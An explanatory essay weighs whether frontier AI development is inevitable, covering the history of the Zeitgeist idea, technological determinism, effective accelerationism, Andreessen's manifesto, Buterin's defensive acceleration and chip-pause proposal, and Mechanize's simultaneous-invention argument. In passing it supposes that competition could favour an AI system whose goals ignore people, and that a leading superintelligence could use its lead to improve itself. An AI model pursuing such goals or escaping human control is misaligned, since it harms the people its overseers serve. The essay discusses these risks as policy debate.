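# Is AI progress inevitable? The case for unrestricted development and the case for restraint

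## What "spirit of the age" and "inevitable" mean in the argument over AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether anyone should restrain it. Restraint means any deliberate decision to slow, pause, limit or forgo a technology that people could build. Opponents of restraint often argue that building ever more capable AI is natural in the present age, and that holding it back is therefore futile or wrong. Effective accelerationists, members of a movement that formed online in 2022, treat growth as a law of nature, while the 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written" argues from the many devices that several people invented at about the same time. Supporters of restraint reply that societies have slowed or stopped technologies before and could do the same with frontier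 AI.

Much of the argument depends on two expressions that both sides use loosely. "The spirit of the age", or *Zeitgeist* in German, means the ideas and aims that characterise a period and shape what its people do. "Inevitable" comes from a separate line of thought about machines, and people use it to make at least four different claims.

### The spirit of the age, from Herder to Mill

The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder used the word *Zeitgeist* in 1769 to translate *genius seculi*, a Latin phrase from the work of a contemporary philologist. Herder thought that each civilisation had its own cultural identity, which conflicted with the older view that good ideas reflect timeless truths. The word spread during the French Revolution and the wars that followed, when people needed a name for changes of opinion that no ruler had ordered.

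Its best-known philosophical statement is in the preface to G. W. F. Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*, dated June 1820. Hegel called every individual "a son of his time" and described philosophy as its own time grasped in thought. A person could no more leap out of the present, he wrote, than jump over the island of Rhodes. He concluded that philosophy cannot tell the state what it should be, and that it comes too late to give advice anyway, because people understand a form of life only once it has grown old. He compared philosophy to the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, which takes flight at dusk. This makes Hegel hard to cite in support of claims about what a period is for when that period is still under way.

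In 1825 the English critic William Hazlitt published *The Spirit of the Age*, a set of portraits of his contemporaries, including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the poets Wordsworth and Byron. Hazlitt called Wordsworth's genius a pure emanation of the age and thought nobody would have heard of him in any other period. In the chapter on Coleridge, he called his own time an age of talkers and not of doers, worn out by admiring what earlier generations had achieved.

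Four years later Thomas Carlyle, in *Signs of the Times*, saw frantic activity in the same country. He wrote that if he had to choose one epithet for the age, it would be "the Mechanical Age". Machines were taking over work from weavers, sailors and horses. He was more troubled by the spread of mechanical habits to education, religion, science and politics, where reformers expected a well-designed constitution to produce happiness by itself. He thought people had grown mechanical in their thoughts and feelings as well as in their work.

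Both sides of the AI dispute could quote Carlyle. He believed that the age was advancing and that life consists in struggling forward, never in turning back. But he denied that machinery had any hold on people beyond the one they gave it, and called its fetters "chains of our own forging". He observed that the faith in mechanism seems inevitable to those living in the middle of it, although it "has been, and might again be otherwise". He also thought that fatalism made itself true, because people who pleaded the force of circumstances had "argued away all force" from themselves. A modern regulator would find little practical help in the essay, since Carlyle trusted only the reform that each person carries out on himself.

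In *The Spirit of the Age*, a series of newspaper articles from 1831, John Stuart Mill doubted that the phrase appeared in any work more than fifty years old, and he took its newness as evidence of how people saw their own times. He argued that people start comparing their times with others only when they believe their own are very different, and that the change then delights some and terrifies others. He called his own time an "age of transition", in which mankind had outgrown old institutions and doctrines but had not yet acquired new ones.

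Mill said that "outgrown" was not a compliment. A man of twenty-six may be no better or happier than he was at six, but he can no longer wear the same jacket. Mill also rejected the flattering theory that his contemporaries had dropped old opinions because they had become wiser. He thought they had done so because they discussed more, and discussion exposes errors more reliably than it finds truths. He sounds like Hegel when he says that nobody can escape their age, and that anyone who wants to be useful in it must share something of its character. But he added that people can influence the future only by acting in the present.

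### What a period values, and where history is going

These writers treat two claims as one, though they need different evidence. The first is that many people in a given period value certain things and act accordingly. The second is that history moves towards some end and that the values of a period are a stage on the way.

In *What is Zeitgeist?* (2019), the sociologist Monika Krause explains how the description could be made testable. She treats a zeitgeist as a hypothesis about a pattern in what people do and mean. The pattern must belong to a particular period, link different areas of life and social groups, and extend across countries. Neither a fashion nor an architectural style is enough, because a fashion can stay within one field and an architectural style can return centuries later. Her examples include the fascination with luxury and death in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth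 centuries, and the mixture of politics, dress, music and manners that people now call "1968". She also drops the old assumption that each period has a single spirit.

Enthusiasm for AI arguably fits this definition. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits found advocates in business, science, higher education and national security making the same case, that AI is coming and anyone who hesitates will fall behind. But alarm about AI crosses boundaries just as easily. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), published in Technology and Society, the historian G. Pascal Zachary collects warnings from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, former president Joe Biden, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Anthropic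 fits both patterns because it builds frontier models and warns against them. Someone who says that AI development expresses the spirit of the age has picked one spirit and left out another, much as Hazlitt picked talk and Carlyle, writing four years apart from him, picked machinery.

Claims about the direction of history need far more evidence than a survey of opinion can provide. Hegel made such a claim in his Berlin lectures on world history, which present the past as the gradual working out of reason. Mill made a milder one when he wrote that every age contains the germ of all later ages, as an acorn contains a forest. According to Krause, once people combined the idea of the zeitgeist with a belief in progress, they could regard current ideas as good and true because they were current. Critics on the left and the right responded by dismissing some ideas as merely the zeitgeist, a passing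 departure from lasting values.

One sentence in Hegel's preface looks like the clearest statement of this approval: "What is rational is real; And what is real is rational". Dina Emundts (2025), in *The Method of Hegel’s Philosophy of Right*, reads it as advice on method. On her reading, Hegel wanted philosophers to start from existing institutions and think through how they fit together, because a critic who ignores what exists can offer only wishes. She argues that these passages do not support the charge that Hegel accommodated himself to the Prussian state, though she does not clear him of it. If she is right, a person can be a child of their time and still criticise it.

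### Technological determinism, strong and weak

Technological determinists see machines, rather than ideas, as the driving force. They claim that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to the result. In the strong form, both claims hold almost without exception. The French thinker Jacques Ellul came close to this view in the 1960s. Zimmerman (2026), in an essay for the magazine *Palladium*, sums up Ellul's position as the belief that humanity is on a fixed path towards less and less freedom, with modern people trading their liberty for goods and services.

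The standard text for the weak form is "Do Machines Make History?", which the American economist Robert Heilbroner published in 1967. Heilbroner argued that technology follows a rough sequence, because a society cannot build a hydroelectric plant before it has mastered steam, or a steam engine before it can work metal accurately enough. He also argued that a given set of machines requires a certain kind of workforce and organisation of work. He qualified both points by noting that invention is itself a social activity, which people direct by what they reward and pay for. Above all, he tied the power of machines over society to a historical period in which capitalism had freed technical change while the public bodies that might guide it were still rudimentary. This kind of determinism would therefore weaken if those bodies grew stronger.

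The historian Thomas Hughes argued that society has most influence over a technology while it is young, an idea he called "technological momentum". As the technology grows, investment, jobs and habits build up around it, and it increasingly shapes society. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to decide about restraint early, since a choice that is open now may be very hard to make in twenty years.

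Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, worried less about whether technology runs by itself than about people behaving as though it did. He used the term "technological somnambulism" for the way people sleepwalk through changes to the conditions of their own lives. In a later essay, which Zachary quotes at length in Technology and Society, Winner wrote that scholars of technology had come to stress the many points at which social groups negotiate what a machine will be, while most people outside universities believed they had to scramble to keep up with developments that were not open to anyone's deliberation. He found the scholars' theories good for reconstructing past choices but nearly useless for present ones.

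Zachary thinks that nothing has changed, and his main example is Senator Sanders. In an October 2025 video, Sanders said AI will transform the country, then proposed a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the rich and national health care. Sanders denies that mass hardship is inevitable, but Zachary thinks that he, like most prominent people who speak about AI, takes the technology's arrival as given and leaves society to adjust.

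In *What Technology Wants*, the writer Kevin Kelly defended a biological version of determinism, in which technology evolves like a living thing. The biologist Jerry Coyne objected, with good reason, that real evolution depends heavily on accident. Zimmerman sides with Coyne. He accepts that inventions build on earlier ones, in what technologists call a technology tree, but holds that human effort decides which branches grow and how far. His own position shows that a person can reject determinism and still favour building. He founded an AI start-up and invests in technology companies, and he concludes that people can always build something new to escape the problems of what they built before.

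### The argument for unrestricted development

With these ideas in place, the case against restraint can stand as five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI expresses the spirit of the present age.
2. People will build ever more capable AI whatever anyone decides.
3. Nobody should resist what expresses the age.
4. Restraint only benefits rivals.
5. Delay costs lives that better AI would have saved.

Therefore, nobody should restrain the development of AI.

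The first three premises form a chain. If the aims of an age shape what everyone in it wants, then nobody is independent enough of those aims to stop what they produce, and it gets built. The third premise turns this forecast into a rule of conduct. Each step can be challenged. An age may have several spirits, and people may want something badly but fail to make it, or find that they want something else more. The rule of conduct needs the most additional support, because the forecast provides none. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740 that no statement of what is or will be can by itself settle what ought to be, a problem known as the is-ought gap. To get from "people will build AI" to "people should build AI", an arguer has to add and defend a premise about what is good.

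Belief in progress could fill the gap if whatever is newest were also best, but Carlyle offers a counterexample. The Puritans of New England sincerely persecuted witches, then came to their senses and wept over what they had done. Carlyle used the episode to show how a conviction can spread from a few minds to a whole community of sane people. Resisting that conviction would have been right, even though it fully expressed its time and place.

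The second and third premises are also in tension. Telling people not to resist makes sense only if their resistance might succeed, so if the second premise is true without qualification, the third is pointless.

The fourth premise, usually called the race argument, does not depend on the idea of a Zeitgeist. It holds that if one country stops, a hostile one will take the lead. Whether that is right depends on how rivals would behave and whether they could reach an agreement that each could verify. Eisikovits, who rejects the general claim of inevitability, grants that the race argument has real force in military matters. He objects to accepting it completely, because that draws attention away from arms control and from poor countries that cannot compete and may find the weapons deployed on their territory.

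The claim that delay leads to avoidable deaths doesn't depend on Hegel either. It rests on an estimate of how many people better medicine or greater wealth would save, weighed against the number a badly built system might harm. An opponent has to dispute the estimate or the weighing.

Both of these arguments also assume that people can choose to slow AI development, which the strongest form of inevitability rules out. A country can lose a race by holding back only if it can hold back, and delay can lead to deaths only if delay is possible. People who use all five premises together must therefore mean something narrower by "inevitable" than that no decision makes any difference.

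### Whether, when, in what form and by whom

The narrower meanings come apart once the claim has to answer a definite question.

The broadest question is *whether* anyone will ever build a technology. A determinist is hardest to prove wrong on this question, because fifty years without the technology do not refute the prediction that somebody will build it eventually. Because that prediction has no date, it also offers little guidance to people who have to act this year.

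An inevitable discovery may still come in five years or in fifty, and the timing can determine what else is ready when it does. For AI, much depends on the progress of alignment, the work of making a system reliably pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Someone may accept that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task) will arrive one day and still think it very important that alignment work be finished first.

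*In what form* covers design, surroundings and permitted uses. Eisikovits gives the motor car as an example: its dominance, and that of the roads and other infrastructure it needs, looks inevitable only in hindsight. His more recent case is the smartphone. For about fifteen years Americans treated phones and social media as a fact of life. Then evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health began to appear, and school districts started to ban phones. He concludes that what seemed fixed turned out to be alterable. That is correct as far as it goes, but the phones did not disappear. Schools changed where and when children could use them, so the example is good evidence about form and weak evidence about whether anyone can stop a technology altogether. (Eisikovits also leaned on how little AI had done for the economy by mid-2024. That part of his case has aged badly, and the phone example does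 not need it.)

The race argument is about who will develop AI, and general theories of technology are least informative on that question. Even if inventions follow a sequence, the sequence does not specify which country or company will take the next step, or whether it will be a public laboratory or a private firm.

A speaker can easily defend the claim of inevitability on one question and then treat it as settled on another. Eisikovits reports that advocates of AI compare sceptics to the hand weavers who fought the mechanical loom in the early nineteenth century. The weavers' defeat is some evidence that the looms were coming, but it does not show that the owners' terms were the only ones available. Eisikovits adds that people who sell AI benefit if it seems inevitable. That is a reason to ask them for evidence, but it does not make them wrong.

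### Kinds of restraint

Restraint varies as much as inevitability does, and each kind bears mainly on one of the four questions.

| Kind of restraint | What the people who adopt it do | Question it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Limit how fast capabilities grow, while development continues | When |
| Pause | Stop developing more capable models for a time, or until developers meet a condition | When |
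| Limits on design | Require safeguards, or rule out particular capabilities | In what form |
| Limits on use | Keep the technology out of certain places or tasks | In what form |
| Limits on holders | Allow only some states, companies or laboratories to build it | By whom |
| Prohibition | Forbid anyone to build it | Whether |

An argument against one row may not apply to the others. Proof that people will build superintelligence at some point would count against a permanent prohibition, though even a prohibition that eventually failed might have delayed superintelligence by decades. Such proof would not count against pacing, a pause or a rule about safeguards. Likewise, the success of a mild measure, such as a phone ban in schools, does not show that a prohibition would hold.

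Measures that help people live with a technology do not count as restraint. Sanders's shorter working week, for example, would leave developers free to build whatever they liked. The "guardrails" that politicians and companies recommend count as restraint only if they require a developer to hold something back. Zachary complains in Technology and Society that guardrails have become the most that people aim for, and that hardly anyone now proposes to choose what drives the technology.

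The kinds of restraint also differ in who decides and whom the decision binds. Scientists can agree not to run an experiment, a company can hold back a model, a legislature can bind every firm in its territory, and governments can bind one another by treaty. The race argument is strongest against a country or company stopping alone. An agreement that includes its main rivals removes the advantage they would gain if only it stopped, provided each party can tell whether the others are complying.

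## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto: growth as a law of nature

Effective accelerationists oppose most restraint on AI, whoever adopts it. Their founding argument starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and has little to do with rivals. Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological change and neither steer nor slow it. The "effective" variety, or e/acc, dates from May 2022, when a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc's founders thought that fear of the future was paralysing the technology industry. They blamed AI safety researchers and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and whose name e/acc mocks. In late 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist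 who had worked at Google.

Marc Andreessen, an admirer of Verdon and co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his own manifesto in October 2023. Verdon argues mostly from physics and Andreessen mostly from economics, so an objection that defeats one argument may not apply to the other, though people often treat the two texts as one creed.

### From thermodynamics to markets

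In July 2022 Verdon posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that begins with the origin of life. He borrows the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which is that matter receiving energy from an outside source can rearrange itself into forms good at absorbing that energy and shedding it as heat. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, like the energy in sunlight or sugar. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy and matter have spread out. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. On this view, living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster.

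Intelligence is the next stage in Verdon's account. It does the work of evolution in less time, by letting an organism spot patterns that help it gain resources. Verdon supposes that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. He calls companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for resources inside the larger organism of civilisation. He also calls capitalism a form of intelligence, because it keeps moving resources to whichever meta-organisms prove useful.

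Verdon therefore argues against central control. He says regulators use simple models of a chaotic system that they can only partly observe, and an error at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everyone below. He also argues that central control reduces the variety a population needs in order to adapt, so people should let the market determine what a new technology is good for. Verdon asks for "faith" in this process and says that e/acc follows the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. He gives AI a special place because he expects that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars. He calls himself a post-humanist.

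### What the physics establishes

England built on a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Take a small system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, and push it with some outside force. Compare the probability that it follows a certain path with the probability that it retraces the path when the pushing runs backwards:

p(forward) / p(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat the system releases along the path, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that releases heat is hard to undo. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse.

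In 2013 England used this relation to calculate the least heat a self-copying system must release, given how fast it grows and decays. He and his colleagues later compared two outcomes that a driven system might reach from the same starting point. The relative probability of the outcomes depends on how much energy each one stores, how easily the system could return from each to the start, and how much work it absorbed on the way. All else equal, the system is more likely to end up where it reliably absorbed more work. This could explain how matter comes to look well fitted to its energy source without genetic inheritance. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England found support for the idea in simulated chemical networks, which tended to settle into rare mixtures finely tuned to the available energy.

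When Verdon writes "exponentially favors", he accounts for the absorbed work but omits the condition that everything else is equal. An arrangement can be energetically favourable and still fail to form because no quick path leads to it. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, for example, but turns into it too slowly for anyone to notice. Thermodynamics does not determine how fast such changes happen, which is what accelerationists care about.

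The extension to companies and states is an analogy. A firm and the ministry that regulates it both obey the laws of thermodynamics, and England's equations give no reason to favour either. Bodies also spend a good deal of energy stopping their own cells from multiplying, so if civilisation is an organism, regulation might be one of its adaptations.

Verdon also changes his measure of success halfway through. In his early points, successful matter turns free energy into entropy. By that standard a forest fire does better than a forest, since it burns in an afternoon what the trees took decades to store. When he describes the will of the universe, he writes of turning free energy into "utility" instead. Utility is not a physical quantity, so somebody has to decide what is useful and to whom, and much of the disagreement over AI is about that decision.

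His appeal to biology has a similar gap. The geneticist R. A. Fisher proved in 1930 that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variance in fitness. Fitness here means success in reproducing, not welfare. Anyone applying the theorem to markets would also have to show that firms pass on their qualities about as reliably as parents pass on genes.

The arguments that people at the top know too little and that errors spread are much better, and they don't depend on physics. Economists had made them for decades. They also apply to developers, since a company that releases a powerful system to the whole world is acting on a partial understanding of something it cannot fully observe.

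Verdon says nobody need worry about creating a "zombie" superintelligence, meaning powerful AI with no inner experience, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious minds. England's work does not support this claim, because it does not deal with consciousness. If consciousness used energy without bringing any advantage, then by Verdon's own reasoning it would disappear.

### The debt to Nick Land

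In a footnote, Verdon credits the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon also takes from Land the phrase "technocapital singularity", for the end point of acceleration. In the 1990s, while teaching at Warwick University, Land wrote essays in which markets pay for better machines, better machines enlarge markets, and the loop speeds up until it no longer needs people. In "Meltdown" (1994) he wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He described capitalism as an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human work and desire.

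Land did not present this as good news for anyone alive, and he left his readers little to do about it. In Verdon's more encouraging version, people who found companies and resist regulation help the process along, and the reward is a bigger and cleverer civilisation. The two men's followers also differ politically. According to The New Atlantis, technology workers who turned to Land after 2016 helped to form the neoreactionary movement, which wanted to replace liberal democracy with monarchy and traditional values. In one informal Twitter poll, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right.

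Someone who accepted Land's description and cared about human beings would have a strong reason to control capitalism while they still could. e/acc's optimism therefore comes from a belief that does not follow from Verdon's physics, which is that people, or minds worth caring about, will benefit from the process.

### Andreessen's case for growth

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, about 5,200 words in 15 parts, on his firm's website. He lists Jezos and Land among his "patron saints" and borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" for technology and markets working together. But he insists that this machine serves people. In a passage that Jones (2023) quoted in Fortune, he writes that humans are "the apex predator" and that "the lightning works for us". Land, by contrast, described the machine as using people, and Verdon asks people to serve a process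 larger than themselves.

Most of the manifesto is economics. Andreessen argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he says, only technology can keep growth going, and growth pays for nearly everything else people value. His case for markets relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner could gather the knowledge that millions of buyers and sellers reveal through prices. Andreessen calls the market a discovery machine because sellers learn what people want by offering things, and those who guess wrong go out of business. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while everyone else gets the rest.

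The evidence supports much of this, but less of it bears on AI safety than Andreessen suggests. Hayek was arguing against planning a whole economy. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on poisonous substances, and he noted that the price of a factory's goods leaves out the damage done by its smoke. A customer soon learns whether an AI system writes good code, but its price doesn't show the customer or the seller how much an accident would harm everyone else. By Nordhaus's figure, innovators keep a fiftieth of the benefit of their innovations. If that is because most effects fall on other people, innovators may also bear only a small part of the harm.

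Andreessen also makes a harsher moral claim. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths a blocked AI system could have prevented are "a form of murder". The factual part is plausible. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it also delays cures, and people will die waiting for them. But calling these deaths murder assumes that failing to hasten a cure is the same as killing. By that standard, any government that funds museums when it could fund hospitals commits murder. Even if deaths from delay aren't murder, they matter a great deal, but so do the deaths that a badly built system might cause. Andreessen lists "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or something about as bad, among his enemy ideas and does not weigh it against the harm of delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in a 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

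The manifesto's claims about nature are fewer and weaker. Andreessen writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", but for most of recorded history income per person barely rose, and many societies still lasted for centuries. He also thinks the human population could easily reach 50 billion and keep rising as people settle other planets. According to VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he believes market-driven progress will "invariably" lead to betterment. The economic evidence supports only "usually", and the exceptions matter a great deal if a single failure could be irreversible. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, called the manifesto both political and utopian, which Andreessen denied. The artist Ben Grosser responded by blacking out most of the text, leaving whole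 passages with little more than "growth", "more" and commas.

### From "nature tends this way" to "we should help"

Even if Verdon were right that the universe favours minds that capture more and more energy, he would still need to give people a reason to help. A reader who commented under his notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. The doctor tells her it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem, and explains the nitrogen cycle. His science may be sound, but it doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

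Philosophers and scientists had this argument long before e/acc, because many Victorians drew social lessons from the theory of evolution. T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had defended Darwin in public for thirty years, attacked the practice in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral ones had too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He also warned that "fittest" does not mean "best", since the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae if the climate cooled enough. Huxley concluded that society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process", not by imitating it or running away from it.

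There is a case similar to his lichens in the dispute over AI. If competition rewards whatever gathers resources fastest, the winner could be a system whose goals take no account of people. Verdon would have to call that system an advance unless he used another standard.

An accelerationist can object that Huxley set ethics against nature as though human beings stood outside it. Huxley acknowledged this difficulty in an essay he added in 1894, where he compared society to a garden that a gardener has to defend against the wild plants around it, and granted that the gardener is also part of nature. But if markets and laboratories are natural because people are, so are treaties, safety laws and pauses. If everything people do counts as the will of the universe, appealing to that will cannot help anyone choose between development and restraint.

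Ten years after the lecture, the philosopher G. E. Moore examined the language of such arguments in *Principia Ethica*. He criticized Herbert Spencer for writing as if more evolved conduct were better conduct. Moore pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive. A biologist can explain what caused that outcome but has no special authority to call it good. Somebody who knows that a way of life is more evolved can still sensibly ask whether it is better. If "better" meant "more evolved", that question would be as empty as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore acknowledged that Spencer sometimes relied on a separate standard, pleasure. Evolution might then serve as a rough guide to what is better, but someone would first have to show that more evolved conduct brings more pleasure.

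Later philosophers found a weakness in this test. People could sensibly ask whether water was H2O before chemists showed that it is, so goodness might also turn out to be the capture of free energy, even though the question sounds open today. But chemists established this by showing that H2O explains how water behaves. Verdon gives no comparable explanation of goodness, and the forest fire is evidence against his view.

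Karl Popper's objection to "moral futurism" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) applies especially well to one passage in Verdon's notes. Popper used the term for the belief that the right side is the side that will win. He found it in Karl Marx, who expected the working class to triumph and, on Popper's reading, treated its coming victory as a reason to adopt its morality. Popper replied that even with a perfect forecast, each person would still have to decide whether to accept the morality of the future. Verdon predicts that people will one day see attachment to the human form the way they now see the belief that the Sun circles the Earth. They may, but that would not show the attachment to be mistaken. Copernicus was right because of how the planets move, whether or not anyone came to agree with him.

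### Defending growth by its record

None of these objections shows that growth is bad. An accelerationist can give up the thermodynamics and point to what growth has done. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, presents such evidence in *My techno-optimism* (2023), written partly as a reply to Andreessen. His chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for both world wars, the 1918 influenza and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, but they are much smaller than the rise that came from better food, sanitation and medicine. He also thinks American drug regulators are far too slow, because they worry about the few who die in a failed trial and overlook the many who die waiting for approval.

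A second version of the defence deals with danger directly. In *AI acceleration*, the writer James Pethokoukis argues that growth makes societies rich and capable enough to handle unforeseen threats. He draws on a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which faster progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe, partly because a society spends less time in dangerous stages and partly because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The second mechanism works only if somebody gives up that consumption, so the model does not support leaving everything to the market. Pethokoukis also reports the economist Charles Jones's finding that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, though longer lives might justify some risk.

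The historical record is the accelerationists' best argument, but relying on it means giving up the claim that growth is a law of nature. A record is evidence about the technologies in it, and the next technology may differ. Buterin thinks AI does. He groups it with the few events in which one kind of creature overtook another, such as humans surpassing apes, and charts of life expectancy don't cover such events. The record also includes many deliberate corrections. Buterin's examples are the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels, which became cheap after governments and companies paid for decades of research. He denies that a "techno-capital machine" did these things by itself.

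Once accelerationists base their argument on results, they also have to allow that some technologies may produce bad ones. In a 2024 debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, Verdon eventually agreed that it might be right to ban some technologies, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a viewer who leaned towards Verdon's side. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, treated Verdon in the debate almost as a separate character from his Twitter persona, Jezos. The movement's founders have also said repeatedly that they support work on alignment and object only to letting fear direct technology. These positions leave more room for restraint than e/acc's slogans might suggest.

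### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed that builders speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people, rather than those that make it easier to attack them. He called this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He also wants protection that doesn't depend on a powerful central authority. His model is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it remain free and loosely governed.

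Buterin's essay covers infrastructure that keeps working in wartime, defences against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what is true. For disease, he lists air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that local laboratories could make from published instructions. Some inventions are hard to classify. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral, but admits that a technology's role may change over time. Investors have taken up the idea. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a programme that gives founders of defensive companies twelve weeks' living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000.

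Buterin emphasizes human choice, but he writes that someone will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government can police every laptop. He therefore hopes that people will join their minds more and more closely to AI, first through better tools and later through brain implants. The questions he leaves open are when superintelligence will arrive, how it will be designed and who will be in charge.

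Critics from AI safety told Buterin that this was too slow. If superintelligence might be only a few years away, they argued, there would be no time to build all the defences first, and somebody would have to hold back the dangerous work. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay and answered it in *d/acc* (2025). His first measure is legal liability for people who use AI, companies that develop or offer it, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do harm. Liability would give those owners a reason to secure their equipment.

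If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. Each set of signatures would authorise every chip or none, so nobody could exempt an army or a favoured company. Consumer devices would be exempt. Buterin expects the scheme to provide only a little extra time, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

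In the same essay, Buterin argues against slowing technology in general, because delay does enormous harm and whoever cheats on an agreement gets ahead. He grants that restraint has had some success, for example in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it "cannot work forever". This is a poor objection to a pause, which nobody intends to last forever, and his own chip scheme makes sense only if a delay of a year or two is worth having. A more serious problem is that the scheme needs rival governments to cooperate, and Buterin himself thinks the world is becoming less cooperative.

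### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Accelerationists still argue from physics, but they now argue at least as much about power. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast debate from Andreessen's firm, a16z crypto, began with thermodynamics, which took up some of the first half-hour. Buterin and Verdon, who by then ran the computer hardware company Extropic, went on to discuss open-source AI, whether to slow development, and how people might keep control of autonomous systems. When the firm reposted the debate in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration*, it described the subject as concentrated power and who benefits from AI. It has also released an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The older argument is still in circulation. On 1 January 2026 the firm republished a 2023 interview, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

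The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC summarises Verdon's present position as saying that open competition spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Buterin replies that a single company or government controlling frontier AI would be as dangerous as a nuclear monopoly. Both men fear concentrated power but disagree about what causes it, and evidence from actual industries can help settle that disagreement. Buterin's evidence comes from Ethereum, where one program once ran more than 70% of the network. Its share fell below 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. He expects superintelligent AI to be harder to keep in balance, since the strongest system could use its lead to improve itself.

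Belief in a duty to build AI quickly has spread well beyond self-described accelerationists. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, finds it behind the June 2026 share offering of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which briefly made Musk the first trillionaire. SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the industry is close to creating AI that surpasses any human. Maréchal traces the excitement to a belief that such AI would solve humanity's problems, so that building it as fast as possible becomes a moral imperative as well as an investment. Maréchal goes too far in describing the expected AI as omniscient and omnipotent, since investors can profit from AI that is neither. But an offering that adds so much to one man's fortune is poor evidence that competition in AI spreads power widely.

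## "The future of AI is already written": the argument from simultaneous invention

Verdon and Andreessen urge people to build faster. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone urges or chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain who picks a destination. Barriers can hold up the water for a while but cannot keep it from the valley floor.

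### From the technology tree to full automation

Barnett and colleagues begin with the technology tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could build a telescope until somebody had learned to grind lenses. They infer that people discover this tree rather than design it.

"The future of AI is already written" bases part of its argument on the fact that different people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for nearly identical telephones, Bell's as the fifth entry of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. The rest of the evidence comes from societies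 that developed similar technologies and institutions without any contact with each other, such as the irrigated fields, street grids and tax officials that Hernán Cortés found among the Aztecs in 1519.

"The future of AI is already written" concludes that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. Its example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Based on the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, the essay estimates that enough computing power for such a model became available only around 2020.

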